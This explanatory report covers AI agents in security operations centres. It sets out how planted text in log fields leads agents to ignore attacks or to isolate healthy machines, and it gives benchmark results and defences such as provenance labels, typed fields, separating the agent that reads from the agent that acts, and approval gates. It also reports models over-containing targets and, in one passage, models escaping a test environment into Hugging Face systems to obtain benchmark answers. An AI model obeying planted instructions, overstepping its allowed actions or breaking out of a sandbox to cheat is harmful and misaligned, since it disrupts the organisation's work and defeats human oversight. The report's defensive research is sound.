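### An ignored attack and a self-inflicted outage

So far, the harm has mostly come from the SOC ignoring a real attack. Attackers can also plant text that leads a company to disable its own services, for instance by isolating a healthy server. Koutidis and colleagues, whose action catalogue limits what a model can request, list this kind of disruption among the attacker's goals.

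A model without tools can still cause an attack to be missed by labeling or summarizing it wrongly. It can cause an outage by itself only if it has a credential that allows changes. For example, if an agent can isolate servers, an attacker can take the payroll server offline with a false report about it, without having access to the server.

Telling an agent not to act is a weaker safeguard than removing its ability to act. When Shah instructed the models to report their findings and not run any fixes, most stopped running planted commands almost entirely. Llama 3.3 70B still ran them in 30% of trials, because it had the tools to do so.

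To avoid ignoring an attack, the agent should treat a doubtful record as serious, but to avoid causing an outage, it should not act on that record. A workflow can meet both requirements by sending doubtful cases to an analyst, but an attacker can exploit this by creating many such cases. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, includes these decoy investigations among the effects of planted text, along with preventing the agent from reaching any conclusion.

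### Keeping the origin of each field

Defences can start where a record enters the workflow, with the connector labelling each field by who could write to it. Every later message can keep that label. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes with pointers to the full records, because copying everything is resource-intensive. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if someone alters the record.

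Defenders have to find out which fields outsiders can write. Pasquini and colleagues automate this by sending a unique marker through every public entry point and then searching the telemetry for it. An attacker could use any field that contains the marker. The method misses entry points that the search did not cover.

Labels are more useful to programs and analysts than to the model. Telling GPT-4o mini which fields were untrusted cut the success rate of attacks that claimed false authority from 68% to 15%, but attacks that imitated structure still distorted 75% of summaries. Even when a label is correct, permission to act has to come from a separate policy, because provenance only establishes where information came from (*ContextLure*, 2026). For example, a genuine email from the head of IT may not justify disabling an account.

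### Converting text into typed values

If the model does not need the attacker's words, the workflow can withhold them. Ordinary code reads the field and passes on facts about it in a fixed format. For the browser name in Hansen's sign-in, the triage agent might receive:

```
{
  "field": "browser_name",
  "written_by": "person signing in",
  "record": "signin-88213",
  "length": 212,
  "known_browser": false,
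  "seen_before_on_account": false
}
```

The agent can still detect that something is odd, because a 212-character browser name is unusual. An analyst can open the record to read the original.

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, works in a similar way. It replaces each untrusted value with a neutral name such as "User#12" and uses the same name each time that value appears, so the agent can still tell when two records concern the same user. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. On 12 ordinary repair tasks, run three times each, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without it.

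That drawback may be larger in security work. Somebody repairing a web server rarely needs to know what a visitor typed, but an investigator often does. Code can look up a domain's age and check the domain against a blocklist without showing its name to a model. But an agent or analyst has to read a PowerShell command, because its text is the evidence.

### Separating the reader from the actor

The reader agents in the finance workflow already have no credentials that let them change anything. The agent that acts should also not see the hostile text, but a free-text "reason" field in a reader agent's message could pass the planted explanation to it. A safer message contains only a verdict from a fixed list, the identifiers of the account and laptop, and pointers to the evidence.

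In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested a partial form of separation on agents that run computer networks. They used three small older models and 80 scenarios in which a ticket, log or chat message contained planted text. Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of cases. This fell to 10% when a second model call judged each proposed action without seeing the planted text. The text could still influence that judgement indirectly, because it had shaped the proposal.

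wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* describes a stricter form of separation called CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind. One model writes the plan, and a conventional program enforces rules on every value the plan uses, so outside text cannot rewrite the plan. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that defences of this type suit incident response, where investigators choose each step after seeing the result of the last. A compromise is to let the plan change freely while all the tools are read-only, and to lock the plan once containment begins.

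### Corroboration from a source the attacker does not control

Typed messages do not prevent a false finding, so the workflow can require a second fact that the attacker could not have written before an agent contains anything. In Hansen's case, this could be the firewall's count of the data that left her laptop, or her answer when an analyst phones her. An email from her account would not count, since the attacker may be using it. Two records that repeat the same text count as one source, even if they are in different systems.

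A workflow can apply the same rule to closing alerts, so that no alert closes because of an explanation an outsider wrote. If the browser name mentions an authorised test, a connector can check the company's change records for that test.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) builds this kind of checking into triage. One agent decides what evidence to request, and a program without a language model fetches it from the SIEM and records it in a ledger. The proposed verdict is then challenged with any evidence in the ledger that contradicts it. Text planted by an attacker can't change how the program fetches records, but the records it returns may still contain such text.

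Canale's simulation shows how much an independent source can help. The simulation links signals about the same person, machine or program, so one attack usually raises several alerts. Canale's AI attacker wrote cover stories for seven attacks whose outcome depended on Gemini 4. The model closed two of the targeted alerts, but the SOC missed none of the attacks because each had another alert that the attacker could not reach. The test covered only seven attacks, and the attacker was a small model with a limited budget.

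This protection needs several logs and a reliable way to connect them. Without the inventory that links people to their laptops, Canale's system treated the two as unrelated and raised 64% more false alarms. A team that collects only sign-in records has nothing to compare them with. Requiring a second source also adds delay when the first one was right.

### Checking the action outside the model

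The last check comes after the model chooses an action. Shayoni and colleagues put a program between the model and the network. It allowed a configuration change only if the company's change records showed an approval for that device, that change and that time. A message claiming that a manager had approved the change made no difference. None of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, and all the genuinely approved changes went through. Banning the tool for configuration changes instead left unsafe actions in 5% of attacks, because other tools could also do harm, and blocked every approved change.

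The result assumes that attackers cannot alter the approval records. It also applies only partly to containment, because nobody approves the isolation of Hansen's laptop before the attack begins. A SOC has to rely on the catalogue's checks instead, and these would allow the command if planted text made the agent isolate a healthy staff laptop named in the alert.

A check on commands also doesn't help when the agent ignores an attack, because the agent then issues no command. The decision to close an alert needs its own check. In Canale's design, a fixed policy sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9. Of 127 attacks that the system detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded. Gemini 4 sent analysts the other 25 as well, but it failed to send them four attacks in three further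 simulations. The policy only applies to attacks that the detection rules catch, and the system detected 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had held back when tuning those rules.

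## Deciding when the evidence justifies containment

Even evidence that nobody has tampered with rarely proves that an attack is under way, so an agent often has to act before it can be sure. Acting on a machine, account or domain that was not part of an attack is called wrong containment.

### Finding the attacker and sparing everything else

A test of a containment agent has to measure both whether it finds the real threat and whether it leaves everything else alone, because these are separate abilities. An agent that isolated every machine in the company would be unusable, yet it would score perfectly on a test that counted only contained attacks.

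OpenSec, a simulator released in January 2026, gives a model containment tools and records how it uses them. In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to a second machine, reaches company data and tries to steal it. GPT-5.2 plays the attacker, but a program fixes the order of the stages. The defending model has up to 15 steps in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains and reset user accounts. Another program then compares the model's actions with what happened in the attack. Only executed actions count, so a model gets no credit for recommending that someone isolate a machine.

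The first results covered four models, with 40 episodes each:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with wrong containment | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence on the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

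According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, every model identified the real threat when it acted, but the models also contained targets they should have left alone. GPT-5.2 regularly isolated the machine that the attacker would move to next, and it blocked harmless domains used for billing and personnel. It took most of its actions without first looking up a log that mentioned the target.

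Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted less often, which explains much of why it seems so much more careful. It contained something in 25 episodes and made at least one mistake in 18 of them (72%). DeepSeek v3.2 did so in 26 of the 37 episodes where it contained something (70%). In the other 15 episodes, Sonnet 4.5 investigated without containing anything, and the attacker reached the last stage every time.

Every incident also included text planted by the attacker. OpenSec counts the planted text as successful if the model issues a command containing something that appeared only in that text, such as an invented domain. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions worked in at most 7.5% of episodes. Text disguised as a security notice or a log entry worked more often, in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2, 20% with Sonnet 4.5 and 15% with the other two models. None of the crude orders worked on Sonnet 4.5, nor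 did any of the attempts that used several steps or languages.

### How far to trust the OpenSec results

OpenSec's "false positive rate" is the share of episodes with wrong containment, not the share of actions that were wrong. GPT-5.2's rate was 82.5%. OpenSec also publishes the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions, which was 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and between 0.42 and 0.44 for the other three models. If those ratios cover all episodes together, roughly 30% of each model's containment actions were wrong, so the four models were about equally accurate by that measure.

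Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, so the results do not show what the models would do with harmless alerts, which are most of what a SOC receives. A model that never acted would have a false positive rate of zero, and the scoring has no penalty for failing to contain the attack. OpenSec also counts some debatable actions as mistakes, such as isolating the machine an intruder is likely to reach next, which an experienced analyst might do deliberately. Nobody gave human analysts the same incidents, so it is unclear whether they would have shown more restraint.

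The settings may have made the models hastier than they need to be. The tests capped each reply at 600 tokens and did not request extra reasoning, so Sonnet 4.5 used none. The leaderboard's stated rationale is that this is how the models behave by default, but a company building a containment agent could choose other settings.

The sample is also small. With 40 episodes per model, the approximate 95% intervals are 68–91% for GPT-5.2 and 31–60% for Sonnet 4.5, which suggests a real difference. However, all 40 episodes are at the standard difficulty level, for which OpenSec has only 20 evaluation scenarios. If each scenario ran twice with the same result, the intervals would widen to about 61–93% and 26–66% and overlap.

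Newer models have replaced all four, but the later runs are no more reassuring. In results the project added in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in every episode. Opus wrongly contained something in 97.5% of episodes and Sonnet in 92.5%. Disguised planted text succeeded in 45% and 42.5%, respectively. Both models checked trusted evidence more often than the first four, Opus before 62.6% of its actions and Sonnet before 72.2%. A check counts if the model looked up a trusted record that mentions the target, but a record can mention a machine without giving a reason to isolate it.

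In part of Canale's November simulation, a program isolated a target whenever the triage model called an alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. The program took 16 actions a day, two of which affected harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an outage. It contained 17 attacks, taking a median of 8.9 minutes. Analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32 but took a median of 28.7 minutes.

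The rate of one wrong action in eight depends on how common attacks are, and the simulated company had about 49 a day for 200 people. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the program would take about one correct action a week instead of 14 a day, but it would still take 14 wrong ones a week.

### How many flagged alerts are real

The same effect appears whenever attacks are rare. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. It uses an agent as accurate as the one that Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested at Amazon Web Services, which detected 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of harmless alerts. The agent flags

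20 × 0.971 ≈ 19 real attacks

980 × (1 − 0.734) ≈ 261 harmless alerts

so the share of flagged alerts that are real is

19 / (19 + 261) ≈ 7%.

In the agent's own test, about 60% of the cases were attacks, and 84% of the cases it flagged were real attacks. The agent is equally good in both calculations, and only the base rate, the share of alerts that are attacks, has changed. The base rate also affects human analysts' results. Begimher and colleagues put analysts' detection rate at 85–90% of attacks and say they reject 70–80% of harmless alerts, so at the lower base rate, at best about 8% of the alerts they flagged would be real attacks.

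The agent already finds nearly all attacks, so catching the rest would hardly change the 7%, but halving the number of false alarms would raise it to about 13%. The triage system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* did much better in its test. Of the 1,247 test alerts, 225 came from attacks. The system caught 96.9% of those and wrongly flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, so 95% of the alerts it flagged were real. At the same error rates, that share would fall to just over 60% with 20 attacks per 1,000 alerts, and to about 8% with one attack per 1,000.

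These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same in a new setting, which they may not. When the same system handled a different simulated attack, in which 5.9% of the alerts were real, 90.5% of the alerts it flagged were real, compared with about 84% expected from the error rates in the larger test. A SOC therefore needs to measure the false alarm rate on its own alerts.

### Deriving the containment threshold

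A 7% chance of an attack may be enough to justify one action but not another. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the loss from wrong containment, and L the net loss that correct containment avoids. L is net because isolating an infected machine also disrupts work and may not stop the whole attack.

If the attack is real, containment saves L. If it isn't, containment costs D. The average benefit of containment is therefore

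p × L − (1 − p) × D.

This is positive when

p > D / (D + L).

Suppose that isolating a healthy laptop costs $200 in lost work and isolating an infected one avoids a loss of $20,000. For a server that processes payments, suppose the figures are $150,000 and $400,000.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from wrong containment, D | $200 | $150,000 |
| Net loss avoided by correct containment, L | $20,000 | $400,000 |
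| Threshold, D / (D + L) | 1% | 27% |
| Average result of containment at p = 7% | Gain of $1,214 | Loss of $111,500 |

With these figures, the agent should isolate the laptop and leave the server running, even though the two alerts are equally likely to be real. An attack on the server would do 20 times as much damage as one on the laptop, but isolating the server by mistake would cost 750 times as much, so the server has the higher threshold.

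Isolating a laptop can save money even when it is 93% likely to be healthy. If all 280 flagged alerts concerned laptops, isolating them would avoid about $380,000 in losses, while wrong isolations would cost about $52,000. But an analyst who needs three minutes to release each laptop would spend 13 hours on the 261 healthy ones. Employees who keep losing their connection may also stop reporting it or find ways around the EDR software. The estimate of $200 per wrong isolation is therefore realistic only if wrong isolations are fairly rare.

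### Estimating the two losses

L depends on what would happen without the agent. If an analyst would otherwise look at the alert within half an hour, the agent prevents only the damage that would occur before then. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster than analysts. Suppose that a tenth of the $20,000 loss would occur in those 20 minutes. L is then $2,000, and the laptop's threshold rises to

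200 / (200 + 2,000) ≈ 9%.

The 7% alert should now wait for the analyst. At three in the morning, with nobody on duty, L might be back at $20,000, in which case the agent should act. A SOC could therefore reasonably give the same agent more freedom at night, although staff would take longer to notice a mistake.

D, the cost of wrongly isolating a machine, also changes over time. Isolating L. Hansen's laptop by mistake may cost $200 on an ordinary afternoon but $30,000 just before the payroll deadline, which would put the threshold for isolating it at 60%. The connector that fetches her job from the staff directory would therefore need to fetch the payroll date too.

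Most SOCs will not know either loss precisely, but rough estimates may be enough. Doubling D for the laptop only raises the threshold from 1% to 2%, so the decision at 7% stays the same. For the server, the company would have to be wrong by a factor of five before isolating it at 7% became worthwhile. The estimates matter most when p is close to the threshold, and those are good cases to send to an analyst.

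### Confidence scores as probabilities

The threshold is useful only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the alerts given a probability of 80% turn out to be attacks. Many agents report a confidence between 0 and 1, but that number should be used as p only if it is calibrated.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a case in which an agent was confident but wrong. An employee's mailbox had seven successful sign-ins within three minutes, all from one internal address. The first agent classified this as an attack with a confidence of 0.95. A second agent challenged that conclusion because there were no failed or external sign-ins and mail programs often reconnect this way. A third agent then correctly closed the alert. A workflow that used the first agent's confidence as p would have disabled the employee's account under almost any threshold.

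Canale measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The two Gemini models in the study scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one of them did no better than always saying 50%.

Raising the minimum confidence for automatic containment did not help much. When Canale raised it from 0.8 to 0.95, actions fell from 16 to 14 a day and wrong actions from 2 to 1.3. About 9% were still wrong, whereas with a calibrated score, no more than 5% would be. This part of the simulation covered less than two days, so the comparison rests on only a few mistakes.

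Some confidence scores carry no information. Canale trained a small model on example answers that all had a confidence of 0.9, and the model then scored every alert 0.9. A rule that allowed the model to close alerts only at 0.9 or above therefore never stopped it from closing one.

A SOC can estimate p from its own records instead of using the stated confidence. If 19 of 280 flagged alerts it investigated were attacks, p is about 7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4–10%. That is precise enough to decide about the laptop and the server, since the whole interval lies above one threshold and below the other. The team should estimate p separately for different kinds of alert, and again after it changes the model or the detection rules. Canale suggests another method, adjusting the probability the model internally assigns to its verdict by using alerts kept out of training, but did not test it.

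### Thresholds hidden in training

A model may also have learned a threshold that nobody chose. Canale trained the small triage model further by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

| | Close the alert | Send it to review |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is harmless | +1 | 0 |
| The alert is an attack | −1 | +0.5 |

If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing the alert earns an average reward of 1 − 2p and reviewing it earns 0.5p, so closing earns the higher reward whenever p is below 40%. Few SOCs would knowingly close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had never seen. After the training, it wrongly closed between 57% and 86% of them across four runs.

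Canale suspects that the rewards were responsible but could not confirm it. A penalty of 5 for closing an attack lowers the threshold to about 15%. With that penalty, wrong closures fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose slightly in another.

OpenSec's scoring has a similar weakness. A correct containment earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, so acting raises the expected score when p is above 33%, ignoring a small penalty for each step. But *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* lists a cap of 1 point on the penalty for each type of action, so after two wrong isolations, a third lowers the score by almost nothing. When OpenSec's developer trained a small model on this scoring, the model acted in 75% of episodes and made at least one wrong containment in 70%. The scoring was designed to measure models. Anyone using it to train a containment agent would need to remove the cap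 and add a penalty for missed attacks.

### Linked errors

The formula treats each alert as a separate decision. If the agent misreads a software rollout as an attack, it may reach the same wrong conclusion about 400 laptops and isolate them all, because each isolation looks worthwhile by itself. At $200 each, the estimated cost is $80,000, but a company with most of its staff offline could lose far more. The agent should therefore treat alerts with a common cause as one decision, with D covering all the machines at once.

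Linked errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five ways of having the same model investigate an alert. Each missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts, and all five missed the same 26. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed at most about 17 of the same alerts. The overlap was only partial, since at least one method caught each of the other 199 attacks. Agreement between the methods is therefore some evidence, but an agent that multiplied their error rates together would overestimate its strength.

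### Attackers who provoke containment

A low threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to provoke containment with false evidence. If an agent isolates any laptop with a 1% chance of being infected, a few odd requests that mention the machine may be enough. The attacker can also pick the laptop and the moment, and one who knew about the payroll deadline would choose Hansen's laptop at 16:40. The loss from a provoked isolation will therefore probably be much higher than the $200 average.

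The base rate becomes unreliable in the same way. If 7% of flagged alerts were real last year, that figure comes from a period when attackers may have had no reason to fake an attack. Once they learn that fake evidence triggers containment, they will produce more of it, and the share of flagged alerts that are real will fall.

When D is large, the calculation of p should therefore leave out evidence that outsiders could have written. D is normally small for a laptop, so a company might prefer to accept some isolations that outsiders provoke and rely on the hourly cap to limit them.

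### Checking before acting

Before choosing whether to contain the target or leave it alone, the agent can look for more evidence. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, confirms 90% of real attacks, and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless cases. If p is 7% before the check, then 1,000 such alerts include 70 real attacks, of which the check confirms 63, and 930 harmless cases, of which it confirms 93. A confirmed alert therefore has about a 40% chance of being real, which is enough to justify isolating even the payment server.

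The table shows the average result per alert, before counting any damage during the ten minutes:

| | Contain at once | Check, and contain only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Gain of $1,214 | Gain of $1,241 |
| Payment server | Loss of $111,500 | Gain of $11,250 |

For the laptop, the check is worth only $27. If a real attacker could do more than about $435 of extra damage in ten minutes, the agent should isolate the laptop first and check afterwards. For the server, checking first is better than doing nothing unless the delay adds more than about $180,000 to the loss from a real attack. This assumes the check is independent of the evidence behind the alert.

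A model can reconsider a decision without gathering more evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five methods, including one in which the model reviewed its decision before finalising it. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the model made most of these changes without retrieving a new record. In another method, the model wrote itself questions to verify its answer, which corrected 25 decisions and made 132 right ones wrong.

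An empty search can also mislead. One method dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An agent deciding on containment could make the opposite mistake. It may treat an odd command as an attack because it finds no approved change that explains it, when the company simply keeps poor records.

An agent should check more thoroughly before the action that would do more harm if it were mistaken. The triage system that did best in that comparison averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before passing one to an analyst. This is sensible for triage, because a closed alert gets no further attention, while an unnecessary escalation only takes up an analyst's time. An agent that can isolate the payment server should search most thoroughly before isolating it.

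The agent may also be able to take a milder action while it checks, such as blocking the server's traffic to the suspicious address but leaving payments running. If a mistaken block costs $10,000 and a correct one avoids $300,000 of damage, the threshold for blocking is about 3%. At 7%, the agent can block the address immediately and use the next ten minutes to find out whether the server needs to be isolated.

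## Choosing which actions need human approval

A SOC cannot send every proposed action to an analyst, because analysts have little time and some attacks progress faster than an analyst can respond. It has to decide in advance which commands an agent may send without approval, and what the workflow does when nobody answers an approval request.

### Five levels of autonomy

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, adapted a scale for self-driving cars to security work. It has five levels:

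| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual | Analysts do everything | An analyst reads raw logs and isolates the machine herself |
| 1: Assisted | AI ranks or recommends, and analysts decide | A model scores alerts, and an analyst approves a password reset |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | AI prepares the response and waits for approval of critical actions | Software starts an isolation workflow but waits before isolating a critical server |
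| 3: Conditionally autonomous | AI carries out defined tasks, and analysts supervise | Software removes phishing emails and isolates compromised machines, and an analyst steps in when it flags a doubtful case |
| 4: Fully autonomous | AI handles whole incidents, and analysts audit it and set policy | Software contains ransomware, starts the recovery and writes the report |

It makes more sense to assign a level to each task than to a whole product. The finance workflow could be at Level 3 for isolating ordinary laptops and Level 2 for disabling accounts.

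Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy A a task should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Suppose isolating the payment server has a complexity of 0.5 and a risk of 0.9, trust is 0.8 and both weights are 0.5. Then A = 1 − (0.25 + 0.45) × 0.2 = 0.86, which is just below the Level 4 threshold of about 0.9. If trust is 1, A is also 1, whatever the risk.

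Trust is a weighted average of explainability, past performance and certainty. An agent could therefore gain autonomy by explaining itself more clearly, even if its verdicts were no better. A SOC can use the autonomy levels without the formula and set a maximum level for each action, regardless of trust.

### Approval, veto and review

When an action needs approval, the agent doesn't take it until a person agrees. This suits actions that do a lot of harm when they are wrong, but if the attack is real, the attacker keeps working during the wait.

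With a veto, the agent announces the command and sends it after a set delay unless somebody objects. Alternatively, it acts at once while an analyst watches and can interrupt. The action goes ahead if nobody reads the message, so a veto only works if analysts read quickly. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Alerts waited a median of 23 minutes before an analyst picked them up, and 60% of respondents put the wait at more than 15 minutes. Analysts may read veto messages sooner than ordinary alerts, but they would probably often miss a ten-minute window. A SOC should therefore rely on a veto only for actions it would tolerate even if nobody reviewed them.

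With review afterwards, the agent acts and a person later checks some or all of its actions. This takes the least time, and the reviewer knows how the case turned out. It cannot prevent a mistake, so it suits frequent actions that a team can undo before they cause lasting harm.

Vendors and researchers often call these arrangements human in, on and out of the loop, but they use the terms loosely. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, label Level 3 "human-in-the-loop" and then describe its analysts as on the loop. A buyer will learn more by asking what the product does when nobody responds to an approval request.

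### The case for acting without approval

Advocates of autonomous response point to breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. Kohgadai cites the security company CrowdStrike's 2026 figures for criminal attacks, an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. In the ViB survey, the average alert waited 55 minutes and a thorough investigation then took another 75, so the average intruder would have reached another machine before the investigation began.

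That comparison assumes an analyst who does all the work herself. If an agent has already investigated, approval adds only the time needed to read and answer a request. Automatic containment in Canale's simulation took a median of 8.9 minutes, and five minutes for approval would bring that to about 14 minutes, still well under 29. With or without approval, containment would be too slow to stop an intruder who needs 27 seconds. Approval causes the longest delays at night, when an answer may take hours.

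Advocates also point to uninvestigated alerts, which made up about 28% of alerts at the average organisation in the ViB survey. Sixty percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it put customer data, systems or the business at risk. This is a strong argument for letting agents investigate every alert, but a weaker one for letting them contain threats, because an agent with read-only access can clear the same backlog.

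The newest evidence on attackers who use AI comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

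Five hours is longer than the roughly two hours the average SOC takes to pick up and investigate an alert, so the test doesn't show that such attacks are too fast for human approval. The price of $50 a run is more worrying, because somebody with access to an unrestricted model could attack a hundred companies for $5,000, and analysts would have to deal with the alerts from every attempt.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with greater speed, scale and persistence (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new. Some companies would therefore gain more from fixing those weaknesses than from containing attacks faster.

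### The case for keeping people in charge

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their guidance also includes rules for high-impact actions, which makes most sense if an agent may propose such an action and a person decides. The agencies want human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

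The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. In a low-code workflow, that means a condition block compares each command with a written list. If the agent could label its own command "low-risk", one misleading log entry might be enough for it to skip approval.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, which adds little if those agents share a model and a summary.

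In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) sounded more optimistic, saying that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It was responding to a breach during an OpenAI test, in which models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark. The Directorate still wants humans to approve high-impact or sensitive actions, but it advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses and widen them as they gain confidence. The Five Eyes guidance also recommends increasing autonomy gradually, so the two documents differ mainly in tone.

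Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An intruder needs a flaw that works to get into a payment server, but before isolating that server, the SOC needs the agreement of the people whose payments will stop. A faster agent does not speed up that agreement, but the SOC can reach it before an attack.

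Approval in advance relies on how the agent behaved in the past, so the inconsistent answers that Allie Mellen of Forrester objects to make it less reliable. If an agent handles an alert well nine times out of ten, a manager may watch five good runs and approve it without seeing a bad one. In the ViB survey, which gives some support to Mellen's caution, only 30% of AI users said the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, and 22% put the figure between 50% and 69%.

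Mellen's objection applies less to narrow approvals. A manager who lets an agent "isolate one staff laptop named in the alert, for at most an hour" accepts a known worst case, however the agent reasons. A broader approval, such as "contain threats on staff laptops", relies on the agent's judgement every time it acts.

### What SOCs allow today

Two vendor surveys asked how much autonomy SOCs give to AI. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* comes from a company that sells AI security products. The answers fit the five levels only roughly:

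| | ViB survey | Darktrace survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays no part in decisions (Level 0) | Not among the reported answers | 2% |
| AI analyses or recommends (Level 1) | 57% (13% read-only triage, 44% recommended actions that a person carries out) | 13% |
| AI acts after approval (Level 2) | Not among the reported answers | 70% |
| AI takes some actions alone (Level 3 or above) | 43% (30% low-risk actions, 13% medium-risk as well) | 14% |

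Differences in the survey questions probably explain much of the gap between 43% and 14%. ViB counted low-risk actions, which could include very minor ones, while Darktrace asked about AI that acts independently, including some remediation. Kohgadai does not make clear whether ViB's percentages cover all 250 respondents or only the 40% who already run AI. If they cover about 100 people, the 43% has a margin of error of roughly ten points. No ViB respondent gave AI full autonomy without supervision.

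The training organisation SANS found that much AI use in SOCs happens outside any workflow. Its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of their operations. An approval block does nothing for the other 43%, because an analyst can paste an alert into a chatbot and isolate a machine on its advice, and the logs will record a human decision.

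SANS surveyed another 536 practitioners about AI specifically. One of them wrote, "We tend to treat our AI as a digital intern and check its work", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. Adoption of automated incident response had reached 39%, but only 37% said they trusted AI, according to Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*. The 39% may include playbooks that use no language model. The SANS Institute reports that half of the security leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with only 36% of practitioners. Some leaders may therefore be relying on approval rules that their analysts don't know about.

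### How approval fails

An approval step can fail even when somebody answers every request, because reviewers may rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a 2026 paper, reports that few studies examine how displaying an AI's confidence affects security analysts' decisions, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

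In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). Because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, the experts must have abandoned right answers at a higher rate when it was wrong. Time pressure did not make them switch to the AI's side more often, but it made their errors larger.

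The effort it takes to refuse an action also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An approval form that requires one click to accept but a written explanation to refuse will therefore probably lead people to approve too many actions.

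Experience seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had an incentive to finish quickly and no stake in the task. Where experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to defer to it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

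SOC analysts are experts at their job, so they may resist a bad recommendation better than most people in these experiments. But an analyst with 40 requests in her queue has a reason to finish quickly. Crowley also warns that analysts may lack the expertise to challenge confidently worded, well-formatted output.

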